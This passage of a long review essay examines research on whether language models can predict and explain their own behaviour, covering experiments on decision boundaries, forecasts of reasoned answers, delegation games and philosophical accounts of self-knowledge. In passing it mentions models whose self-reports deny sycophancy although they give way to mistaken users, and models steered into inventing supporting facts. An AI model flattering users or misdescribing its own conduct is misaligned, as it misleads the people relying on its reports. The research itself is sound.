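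Each borrowed explanation was also written to explain another model's answer, not the target's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The researchers then gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from Sonnet's, because the two models had reached the same original answer for different reasons. An outsider trained on GPT-5.2's record might well have identified the right reason, but the researchers did not train one.

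Even a model's own explanation can be badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

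### Finding the smallest change

A model that can identify what its answer depends on should also be able to identify the smallest change that would reverse the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this on seven models. In one task, a model judged whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. It then had to change these details so that it would give the opposite judgment. The researchers ran the model on all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew which changes would work and which was smallest. Two similar tasks concerned income and heart disease.

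They measured alterations by *Gower's distance*, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. The number of bathrooms runs from 1 to 4, so adding one is a change of 1/3 in that feature, or 1/12 averaged over all four. The *excess distance* is then

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

where z is the original house, z′ the model's altered house, and z* the nearest house that the model judges differently.

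When the models were asked for any alteration that would flip their judgment, they nearly always found one, but they changed far more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it returned the largest house allowed. When asked for the smallest alteration, models usually changed too little to flip the judgment. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the smallest alteration more than 32% of the time on any task.

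Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since the three reasoning models picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time. Unstable judgments can't be the whole explanation either, because when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed alterations still failed under every wording.

DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning suggests another cause. In 30 randomly chosen examples about houses, it compared distances correctly but never considered whether its own judgment of the altered house would change. Mayne and colleagues therefore told it to predict its judgment of each candidate before choosing one. The share of alterations that worked rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the successful ones overshot slightly more. The researchers noticed that the model's self-predictions were often wrong, which would make them little help in choosing.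 Nobody had trained it to make such predictions.

Larger models are better at editing a text to change their own answer when the edit doesn't have to be the smallest possible. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would flip. Each doubling of model size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher. But replacing a negative word with a positive one would flip almost any model's classification of a review, so a model needs little self-knowledge to succeed. When the researchers first had the model identify the reasons for its classification, its edits more closely matched human judgments of what mattered, but flipped its own classification less often.

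### Why the results conflict

| Study | What someone had to predict | Was the original answer in view? | Comparison model | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes how often a behavior occurs | Yes, the full response | A different family, trained on the same record | None |
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, hint task | The answer to an exam question without its hint | No | A different family, trained on the same record | 25 points |
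| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | The answer to a similar case, from an explanation | Yes | Other families, without training on the target | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| Mayne and colleagues | The smallest change that flips the answer | Yes | None | Not tested |

The choice of comparison model can't explain the conflict between the first two rows, because both studies used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what explains it. They suggest that self-advantages may be fragile, and note that Binder and colleagues found none in the hint setting, though with a different pair of models. Another possibility is that a model may need far more examples of varied behavior than of hints before any inside information becomes useful.

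I think the kind of prediction matters most. In the hint task, the model only has to produce one letter. Qwen can work out which letter it would choose without the hint, but Llama's own choice is an unreliable guide to Qwen's. In Karvonen and colleagues' task, a model would have to work out how often a behavior appears across many long responses under two different prompts, which is unlikely to be possible in a forward pass. Both models then have to rely on what they learned from the same record.

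The transcript probably narrows the gap further, because Qwen's full response gives Llama information it would otherwise lack about how Qwen understood the prompt. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the hint task with Qwen's original answer in view. If Qwen's advantage mostly disappeared, the transcript would be the main reason for the conflict. If it survived, the length and variety of the behavior would be the more likely reason.

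## Predicting the outcome of reasoning not yet done

If a model could forecast the conclusion of its reasoning before writing it out, a developer might catch a bad decision early. Researchers have proposed a mechanism for forecasting short answers, but it is unlikely to work for reasoning that takes hundreds of forward passes.

### Simulating an answer inside the network

Binder and colleagues propose that a model predicts its own short answers by self-simulation. In their example, the model has to give the second character of its response to "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount". They imagine two steps within one forward pass:

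1. The earlier layers compute the word that the model would output if it had received only the unfinished sentence, for example "Fuji".
2. Later layers extract the second character of that word, and the model outputs "u".

The model never writes "Fuji". If the network arrives at "Fuji" only in its last layers, no layers remain to extract the letter.

Long outputs are harder to predict. To predict the tenth word of a story in one pass, the network would have to compute the first nine in sequence within a fixed number of layers. Binder and colleagues think this is probably why their models failed to predict their own behavior on stories and reviews.

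They did not look inside any model, so their evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The most direct evidence is Guo and colleagues' finding that a trained model's answers and forecasts share some computation. But the model could share computation without first forming the answer and then inspecting it. To test whether it takes these two steps, an experimenter could replace the middle-layer activations for "Fuji" with those for "Everest" and check whether the forecast changes from "u" to "v".

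Naphade and colleagues show that ordinary training can improve self-prediction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to use arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its answers, then asked it what that word would be. Its forecasts improved without any training in forecasting. However, they let it output only the 50 labels, so a learned association between prompt and label would have been enough to improve its forecasts.

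A model may have information about its response without simulating the whole of it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations that four families of models produce while reading a prompt. The probes predicted, better than chance, the length of the response, which animal the model would introduce into a story, and which option it would choose after giving an explanation. The probes may have partly detected the kind of request, which an outsider could also use to guess the length.

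When Dong and colleagues asked the models themselves to estimate the length of their answers, the estimates were far worse than the probes'. Estimates from models without chat training had a correlation near zero with the true lengths, and those from most chat models were only slightly better. So a network can contain information about a long response that the model fails to use when asked for a forecast.

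### How often reasoning changes the answer

If reasoning rarely changes a model's first answer, the model can use that answer to predict its conclusion without any foresight. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained to forecast world events, comparing its immediate answers with its most common answers after reasoning. The two matched on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two other sets. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points.

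Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that a model's final answer can often be predicted from its activations before it starts to reason. They gave five small models four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. On three tasks, their probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 model-task pairs. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most, AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

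Cox and colleagues also flipped many answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations during the reasoning. The models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But reasoning can override an early leaning. When the researchers replaced correct reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

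In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report similar results for decisions about whether to call an outside tool. Probes could decode some of these decisions before the first token of reasoning, and altering the models' activations reversed 7% to 79% of them, depending on the model and test.

The decision can also form much later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that may act or abstain. Probes three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.63 for a classifier given only the text. The probes reached 0.976 only at the end of the reasoning, when the activations may just reflect a conclusion the model has already written down.

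### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues compare forecasts with immediate answers in one of the four tasks of their 796-item benchmark, Introspect-Bench. The table gives the range of scores for ten models without special training.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name a particular word near the start of its own response | 38% to 60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Forecast the probabilities it will give after reasoning | 54% to 70% |
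| Prompt recognition | Pick which of several similar prompts led to its response | 36% to 61% |
| Heads-Up | Guess a secret word from clues that another copy of it wrote | 91% to 99% |

The scores are hard to compare across tasks. Heads-Up is too easy to separate the models, and good clues would help any capable guesser. For prompt recognition, the paper describes five candidate prompts, but its example has three. If there were three, guessing would score 33%, and several models scored barely above that. The word prediction test uses creative-writing requests, and responses to those often open with stock phrases, so its scores are hard to compare with the lower 7% that GPT-4o scored when predicting its third word, before training, in Binder and colleagues' earlier study.

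The ethical dilemmas come closest to testing foresight. Naphade and colleagues combined six moral conflicts (such as loyalty against truth), five relationships, five settings and five complications, and had a model write one dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. Three models, including the one that wrote the dilemmas, then judged each dilemma. The researchers kept the 196 on which the judges disagreed most.

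The model being tested gives probabilities for actions A and B in three ways: after written reasoning (the *reasoned distribution*, p), as a *forecast* (p′), and as an *immediate answer* (p*). The forecasting prompt asks the model what a "future version" of itself will conclude after reasoning step by step, and tells the model to focus on its own biases and tendencies.

The researchers average ten runs of each. They measure the distance from the reasoned distribution with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

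KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 80% after reasoning, forecasts 70%, and says 50% when it answers immediately. The forecast's divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.3) ≈ 0.026

and the immediate answer's is

0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.193

The forecast is much closer, so it contains information about the reasoned conclusion that the immediate answer lacks.

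Naphade and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5.2. On average, its forecasts were much closer than its immediate answers to the distributions of answers it gave after reasoning. They conclude that this "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their long-term behavior, and suggest that developers could monitor decisions as they form instead of waiting for the behavior.

The comparison between models found an average self-advantage (p = 0.021), but that average pools all four tasks, and GPT-5.2 was not among the models compared. The result therefore doesn't show that a model has an advantage in forecasting its own reasoned conclusions.

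### Foresight or a more careful answer

The forecasting prompt might improve the answer without giving the model any insight into its future reasoning. Mentioning a detailed, step-by-step process may lead the model to consider more of the dilemma before it answers. A more careful answer would tend to be closer to the one the model would reach by reasoning, because that reasoning is careful too.

Naphade and colleagues' own account of the mechanism fits this explanation. They examined Qwen3-32B, a different model from GPT-5.2, to find where in the network the forecast and the immediate answer diverge. In a sample dilemma, the two runs' preferences between A and B began to differ at layer 60. At that layer, they looked at *attention*, which sets how much weight the network gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. The forecasting run spread its attention over more of the text,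 while the immediate run gave more weight to the last token.

When the researchers put the forecasting run's attention pattern into the immediate run, it reproduced 23.9% of the shift in preference. They call this spreading of attention *attention diffusion*, and conjecture that it leads to "a more careful and broad analysis of the ethical dilemma". That would be a better way of answering the dilemma, but it wouldn't require the model to represent its future reasoning, or even to treat the question as one about itself.

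The mechanism is also uncertain. More than three quarters of the shift remains unexplained. The forecasting prompt is also longer than the other one, and attention can spread more widely simply because there are more tokens.

Hedging could produce the same result as foresight. KL divergence heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a forecast can score better just by being less extreme. If the reasoned probability of A is 80%, an immediate answer of 99% has a divergence of 0.429, while a forecast of 50% has a divergence of 0.193, even though it doesn't indicate which action the model will favor. This is a real concern here because the researchers kept the dilemmas on which the judges gave strong and opposed answers. Models may well give overconfident immediate answers to such dilemmas and more moderate forecasts.

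As a control, experimenters could score a constant forecast of 50% to measure the benefit of hedging. They could also ask for an immediate answer, using a prompt as long as the forecasting prompt that tells the model to consider the dilemma carefully from every side but doesn't mention a future self. If this answer came as close to the reasoned distribution as the forecast did, there would be no evidence of foresight. A third prompt could ask what AI models in general would conclude after reasoning, as Blandfort and Pawar did for behavioral rates.

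The best test would make a model's careful answer differ from the answer it reaches after written reasoning. For example, experimenters could fine-tune the model so that its written reasoning tends to end in favor of loyalty, while its immediate and careful answers stay the same. A model that can foresee the outcome of its reasoning should then predict the choice that favors loyalty, whereas a model that only answers more carefully should miss the change. The training would probably affect the immediate answers too, so the experimenters would have to measure all the distributions again afterwards.

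A developer may find a careful early answer nearly as useful as a forecast, if it matches what the model later does. The difference between predicting a choice and making it early matters more for philosophy.

### Foreseeing where the reasoning will diverge

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can predict part of the reasoning itself. When a model forecasts the same event several times, its forecasts may rest on different assumptions. A *crux* is a factual question on which the forecasts differ and whose answer could change the conclusion. A model that could name its cruxes in advance would know what to find out before deciding.

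In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-nano forecast the winners of 59 college basketball games, nine times each. Before seeing any of these forecasts, it read all the scouting reports behind them and named the likely cruxes. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one crux it named was whether free throws would be decisive. A crux in the actual forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

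The researchers grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and found that only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual ones. When they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random, the figure was 39.2%. The unshuffled figure was lower because the two lists were about different things, not because the model knew the cruxes and avoided them. Shuffling mixed the lists and so created overlap. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third.

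The model also predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts at most marginally better than another model's. However, the prompt asked for facts on which "reasonable analysts" would disagree, so the model may have answered a general question about basketball instead of one about itself. The model was also small, and a larger one asked directly where its own forecasts would differ might do better.

### Using a forecast to make a decision

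All these tests ask a model to state a forecast, and in doing so it could be imitating the many human descriptions of self-knowledge in its training data. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem with two games in which the model has to act on a forecast. Similar experiments test whether animals skip trials when they are uncertain.

In the *Delegate Game*, the model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The model sees the teammate's record on earlier questions. If it can predict which questions it is likely to get wrong, it should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested the 17 models on the same science and factual questions, and could check whether they kept the ones they had answered correctly.

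A model could succeed by recognizing hard questions without knowing anything about itself, so Ackerman adjusted for the question's topic, length and other signs of difficulty. Many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly, but the remaining correlation was never above about 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how evenly each model had spread probability over the answer options. This measure of uncertainty predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

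Models often used the wrong cues. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. OpenAI's models nearly always kept too many questions for themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. So most models had some information about their own chances of answering correctly but did not use it well enough to benefit the team.

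The Delegate Game requires the model to anticipate whether it will be right, while the *Second Chance Game* requires it to anticipate the answer itself. Ackerman shows the model a question from the earlier test without its previous answer, tells it that answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. A model that can work out what it would have answered can avoid giving the same answer again.

Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt is different. Ackerman measures this with a neutral version, in which the previous response was "lost in transmission", and calculates

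lift = (c_game − c_neutral) / (1 − c_neutral)

where each c is the share of answers that changed. If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its lift is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1. The best models scored about 0.5, and many scored much lower.

A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy in the multiple-choice results of models whose answer probabilities were available. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both sets of questions in a way that none of these strategies could explain. When they changed an answer, they tended to choose the option they had ranked second. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same game, GPT-4.1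 did so in 57% of its changed answers on science questions and 71% on factual questions. Picking at random from the other three options would give 33%.

This is good evidence that some models can use a forecast of their own answer without special training. But the answer is a single letter, which a network can compute in one pass, so the game doesn't test whether models can predict the outcome of longer reasoning. The models also behaved differently from a person who remembers roughly what they would say. Even someone with no idea of their earlier answer would change it 75% of the time by picking among four options at random, and all the models changed theirs less often.

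Another possible explanation is that a model told an answer was wrong may infer that the question is a trick and avoid the most obvious answer, regardless of who gave the wrong one. Experimenters could test this by telling the model that another model's hidden answer was wrong. If it avoided its own first choice just as often, its success in the original game would not depend on treating the earlier answer as its own.

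## Knowing oneself by evidence, by simulation and by deciding

Suppose a friend asks Ana whether she will order dessert tonight. She might say yes because she nearly always does, because she notices a craving, because she imagines the menu arriving and finds herself choosing the cheesecake, or because she has just decided to. In each case she gives the same answer but knows it in a different way. Likewise, we can't tell from a model's correct self-prediction alone how the model arrived at it.

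Philosophers who write about self-knowledge mostly ask how people know their present beliefs, feelings and desires, and less often how people know what they will do. Most think that each person has a way of knowing their own mind that isn't available to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), revised in November 2026, sets out the main rival accounts and notes that they may be compatible, since people may use different methods for different states of mind.

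### Five ways of knowing one's own mind

In *inference from evidence*, we learn about ourselves the way we learn about other people. A man who notices that he has declined his last five party invitations may conclude that he no longer likes parties, and his sister could conclude the same from the same facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, because each of us is always there to observe our own behavior and even to "eavesdrop" on our own silent monologues. Peter Carruthers holds that the "mindreading" system that evolved for understanding other people also interprets our own inner speech and behavior. Quassim Cassam likewise thinks that we have to interpret ourselves to know our attitudes, and that even knowing about a pain can take some effort.

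Such inferences are only as accurate as the theory behind them. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed in 1977, people said they preferred a product because of its quality, although the products were identical and the preference apparently came from how they were arranged. (Qwen3-8B made much the same mistake when it attributed its choice of *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's popularity.) In another study, observers guessed which words would influence people's answers. Their guesses closely matched the participants' own explanations, but neither matched the real influences.

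*Inner detection* seems more direct. Someone who feels a headache starting doesn't appear to infer it from anything. John Locke compared this ability to a sense, and David Armstrong described it as self-scanning, in which a mechanism takes a mental state as input and produces a representation of it. On this account, we have privileged access to our own mental states only because the scanner happens to be connected to our own mind. Armstrong accepted that someone could, in principle, have a scanner connected to another person's. Sydney Shoemaker objected that, if this account were right, a rational person could lack the scanner and watch themselves take an aspirin without realizing they were in pain. He thought this was impossible.

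The closest case in language models is detecting concepts that experimenters inject into the network. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect an anomaly even when they cannot reliably identify the injected concept, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete concepts. That would be a crude inner sense. Detection also has limited use for forecasting, because a future choice does not exist yet. Ana can detect a craving, but she still has to infer that it will lead her to choose cheesecake.

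*Simulation* means imagining a situation and seeing how you respond. In an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor, a woman named Katherine stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She doesn't know whether this is a real wish or an idle thought, so she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. Imagining gives her new evidence, and she infers her wish from it. One of the researchers gives a similar example in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online discussion of Binder and colleagues' study. You might imagine standing at a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, and learn from your choice whether you judge actions by their consequences.

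*Transparency* means answering a question about one's own mind by considering the matter it concerns. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts, such as armies and alliances, as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. If you conclude that war is coming, you say "I believe so". Alex Byrne treats this as an inference from a statement p to "I believe that p". The inference is odd, since p may be true without anybody believing it, but anyone who makes it reaches a true conclusion, because reasoning from p requires believing p.

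Richard Moran argues instead that, as rational thinkers, we are entitled to assume that our reasons shape our beliefs, so we can find out what we believe by considering those reasons. He thinks someone who could learn their own beliefs only from evidence would be alienated from them. Roessler's *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* discusses Matthew Boyle's version of this thought. If an expert said that she must believe war is coming, because she has just judged that it is and her judgments usually express her beliefs, Boyle would want to speak to "the believer herself, not just to her biographer".

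Considering the question may also produce a new belief. Someone who has never thought about a third world war may decide, when asked, that one is likely. Their answer accurately reports what they believe now, but not what they believed a minute ago. This matters for any question about what a person or a model *was already* inclined to think.

*Practical knowledge* is knowledge of what one is doing, or will do, that comes from intending it. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how the speaker would justify them. "I'm going to sneeze" rests on evidence, such as a tickle in the nose. "I'm going to the shop" usually rests on a reason for going, such as having no milk. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, a statement about one's own future action expresses an intention if it makes sense to ask "Why?"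 and expect a reason for acting. A person can intend one thing and expect another. A smoker may say "I'm not going to smoke at the party" as a resolution, but privately expect to smoke.

Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list and the detective's record both include butter, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective should correct his record, but the man should go back for butter, because his mistake was in the shopping rather than the list.

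Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who thinks she is drinking her own coffee and learns that the cup is someone else's. She puts it down and picks up her own, rather than just revising her opinion about whose coffee she is drinking. Campbell also explains Anscombe's claim that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". If the woman didn't know she was drinking her coffee, she would not be drinking it intentionally, so the intentional action depends on the knowledge. Campbell concludes that this knowledge consists in an intention rather than a belief, while David Velleman and Kieran Setiya regard intentions as a kind of belief.

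Deciding to do something is not always enough to know that one will do it. Roessler adds that the person must have a realistic idea of what they are able to do and must not make a mistake in doing it. A smoker who has failed to quit ten times may intend to quit tomorrow, but they probably don't know that they will.

### What tells them apart

We can ask three questions to find out which way of knowing produced a forecast. Would an observer with the same evidence predict the act as well? When the forecast and the act disagree, is the mistake in the forecast or in the act? Does the forecast change when the reasons for acting change, for example when Ana learns that the cheesecake contains nuts, which she is allergic to?

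| Way of knowing | Would an observer with the same evidence do as well? | What is at fault if words and conduct disagree? | Does a new reason change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from evidence | Yes | The forecast | Only as further evidence about the person |
| Inner detection | No, without access to the same state | The report | Only once the state has changed |
| Simulation | Only if the observer responds in the same way | The forecast | Yes, if the imagined situation includes it |
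| Transparency | No, the observer would learn what the observer believes | Disputed | Yes |
| Practical knowledge | No, the observer cannot make the decision | The act, unless the person has changed their mind | Yes, by changing the decision |

The disputed case is a person who says they believe the ice is safe and then refuses to step on it. They may have been wrong about what they believed. But if beliefs are commitments, as Akeel Bilgrami holds, the person may instead have failed to live up to one.

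None of these questions is decisive by itself. Ana's brother might predict her reaction to the nuts because he knows about the allergy, so a forecast can follow her reasons without coming from her own deliberation. An observer may also fail to predict her because they are worse at forecasting, even if Ana has no method they lack.

### Which kind the experiments fit

When a model is trained to predict a *single answer* of its own, its predictions fit simulation best. Binder and colleagues' models usually predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same record of those answers, so they were probably not relying on the record alone. A nearly identical model might have predicted the answers just as well, but we would expect that under simulation too, because such a model responds in nearly the same way.

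If the model forecasts "even" and then outputs 3, the experimenters mark the forecast wrong. Nobody faults the model for not outputting an even number to match its forecast, because the conversation in which it outputs 3 doesn't contain the forecast. So the mismatch counts as an error in forecasting partly because of how the experimenters arrange the test.

Unlike number sequences, business dilemmas contain reasons to weigh. An experimenter could add that a price rise would drive away the poorest customers, and check whether the model's forecast of its choice changes along with the choice itself. Guo and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model to forecast how its answers would change without a hint. However, "Hint: A" is hardly a reason to think A is correct unless the model treats its source as reliable.

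*General self-descriptions* are consistent with inference from evidence, and the evidence is often not about the model itself. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested made no better forecasts from their own records than from other models' records, and they did about as well when the question was about AI agents in general.

When a model forecasts that it will give way to users 0% of the time, the forecast is more like a resolution than an estimate. If the model then gives way, a developer may well say that the behavior was wrong and that the forecast described what the model should have done. But a resolution counts as practical knowledge only if it influences conduct. In Kocielnik and colleagues' tests of sycophancy, self-reports matched behavior only when both were in the same conversation, where the model could read what it had said.

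Victoria McGeer argues that people are good at predicting themselves partly because they can make their predictions come true. Someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits to acting on it. A questionnaire that primes a language model's behavior in the same conversation may produce a simple version of this effect.

Models that correctly describe their own code as insecure are harder to classify, since the description may have the same cause as the code. According to *expressivism*, "I'm in pain" expresses pain directly, much as a wince does, without the speaker first gathering evidence or forming a judgment about their state. A model's description might similarly express its tendency to write insecure code, though philosophers disagree about whether such expressions amount to knowledge.

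Forecasts of a *reasoned conclusion* come closest to transparency. GPT-5.2 may have forecast its verdict on an ethical dilemma by considering the dilemma, as Evans considers the prospects of war. If so, the objection about new beliefs applies directly, because the model may have formed an opinion when asked for a forecast instead of discovering where its reasoning would lead. Fine-tuning the model to reason differently about the same dilemma could distinguish these possibilities. Adding a new reason to the dilemma wouldn't help, because it should affect the forecast in either case.

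The forecast also differs from a decision because, like a first opinion, it leaves the model free to reach a different conclusion. If GPT-5.2 forecasts action A and its later reasoning favors B, we would conclude that the forecast was hasty, not that the model had broken a commitment.

### Why simulation is a hard case

When Ana imagines the menu, she forecasts her order using the same preferences she would use to choose. An observer with only her record would lack those preferences. Simulation resembles deciding in this respect, but it only gives her information about herself. If she orders fruit instead, her forecast was wrong, but she has not gone back on a decision.

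Ana can adopt her forecast as her decision: "Then that's what I'll have." The equivalent step for a model is much less clear. In Binder and colleagues' example, the network computes "Fuji" internally and outputs only the second letter, "u". We could describe this as making the choice early and reporting one letter of it, or as working out what a system like itself would output. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these descriptions, because the forecasts would be the same under either.

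A person also has time to change their mind between imagining an action and taking it. Nothing comparable happens in a model run at temperature 0 with fixed weights and a fixed prompt. Its output can still differ from its forecast, but only because the prompt that asks for the forecast and the prompt that produces the behavior led to different computations.

Simulation may also require very little self-knowledge. A participant in the online discussion imagines a black box that returns whole numbers by some unknown rule. You can find out how often each last digit comes up by running the box many times, without learning anything about the rule. You would have to know something about the box to state the frequencies without running it. Simulation could also explain Binder and colleagues' finding that self-trained models forecast their second and third most likely answers in roughly the right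 proportions. The researchers measured those proportions over many separate forecasts, so a model that simulated one answer per forecast could have produced them without representing any proportion.

Another participant contrasts simulation with a higher-level kind of self-knowledge. Someone who hates slasher films can use that general fact about themselves to predict that they would give one a bad review, without imagining watching it. Binder and colleagues' models mostly failed to predict whether their own film reviews would be positive, which suggests that they had no such fact available or could not use it.

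People also simulate each other, by asking "What would I do in her place?" This makes it harder to count simulation as introspection. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection excludes any process that yields knowledge of one's own and others' minds equally. A model could predict another model's answers by computing its own, so any advantage in predicting itself might come only from resembling itself more than it resembles the other model.

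### Which self a model predicts

A person who predicts their own choice is the same person who later makes it, but in a question to a language model, "you" may refer to several things.

Experimenters who refer to "the model" usually mean the trained network, whose *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) are the same in every conversation. Many copies can run at once, and the copy that makes the forecast is not the one that acts on the prompt. A decision made by the first copy doesn't reach the second. The model is like a person predicting what they will do after they have forgotten the prediction. So the standard experiment can't reveal practical knowledge (knowing what you will do because you have decided to do it), unless the model's intention is already in the weights, as a standing policy of refusing certain requests might be.

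A model can carry out what it announces within the same conversation. If it writes that it will give three reasons, those words are part of the input to every later forward pass. If it then gives only two, we naturally say that it failed to do what it announced, as we do of the man who came home with margarine. Something like practical knowledge is most plausible in this case, which is ruled out when the model makes its prediction in one conversation and acts in another.

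Comșa and Shanahan argue that even a report about something earlier in a conversation may come from several entities instead of one. An experimenter could give a model the history of another model's conversation, and the new model would continue as if it had been there from the start. One could even regard the model as a new instance at every turn. To reduce this problem, they ask for the behavior and the report within a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity, the conversational agent. They add that human memory is also prone to error and open to social influence.

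"You" may also refer to the assistant character. Shanahan has argued elsewhere that a chatbot plays a role, and that we can ascribe beliefs and desires to the character without ascribing them to the network. A forecast can therefore fit the character but not match the network's outputs, which the experimenters count. Writing about AI often portrays an assistant that never gives in to mistaken users, and a model that predicts it will give in 0% of the time may be describing that assistant.

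### Objections to machine introspection, and replies

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models do not introspect at all, and offers three objections, each meant to be sufficient on its own.

The most basic objection is that no lasting subject exists to introspect. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and different steps may run in different data centers. Only the text connects them. Derek Parfit doubted that there is any deep fact about the self, but he still held that a person continues over time only through psychological connections, such as memories and persisting desires, that have the right kind of cause. Zakharova argues that rereading a transcript is not such a connection. A novelist can write a convincingly introspective diary for a fictional character even though the character doesn't exist and so never introspected.

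Zakharova concedes that someone might accept a subject that lasts for a single forward pass. Comșa and Shanahan's single response would last a little longer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that more than text carries over from one pass to the next. It found that models can to some extent recall their earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they have read. A critic could answer that the same network could recompute those representations from the text when no experimenter has interfered.

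The objection matters less for self-prediction than it seems, because a forecast can be accurate about whatever produces the answer in the other conversation, whether or not any subject persists between the two. It matters more for practical knowledge, because whoever decides must, in some sense, still be there to act.

Zakharova's second objection is that a model can be wrong about whose state it is reporting. If I feel hungry, I may be mistaken about whether the feeling is hunger, but it makes no sense to wonder whether I am the one feeling it. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence about elephants lacks this immunity, because the sentence could have come from another system. Zakharova compares it to a person who rereads their own paragraph and judges from its style whether the writer was anxious, which they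 could also do with a stranger's paragraph.

This is convincing about temperature, and Song and colleagues found no advantage when models judged their own sentences. It doesn't apply as easily when a model forecasts an answer it has not yet written, because there is no public text to judge. A related mistake is still possible if a model answers questions about other models by computing its own response. It may correctly work out that some model would say "Honduras" but attribute the answer to the wrong one.

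Philosophers also dispute whether introspection always has this immunity, and self-knowledge in general doesn't. I can conclude from a recording that I have a bad temper, and be wrong because the voice is someone else's. So the objection would show at most that models know themselves by some means other than introspection.

The third objection is that liberal definitions include far too much. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behavior. Zakharova imagines a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor every room, adjust one another and send reports to the owner's phone. It monitors itself and acts on the results, but nobody would say that it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that room temperatures are not mental states. But if the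 readings happened to track the owner's moods, the owner could "introspect" by checking a phone, even though the process would be the same.

Song and colleagues require privileged access, which rules out this case because anyone holding the phone could read the moods equally well. Comșa and Shanahan never meant their looser definition to capture everything about human introspection, so the objection mainly shows that their term implies little, rather than that their account is wrong.

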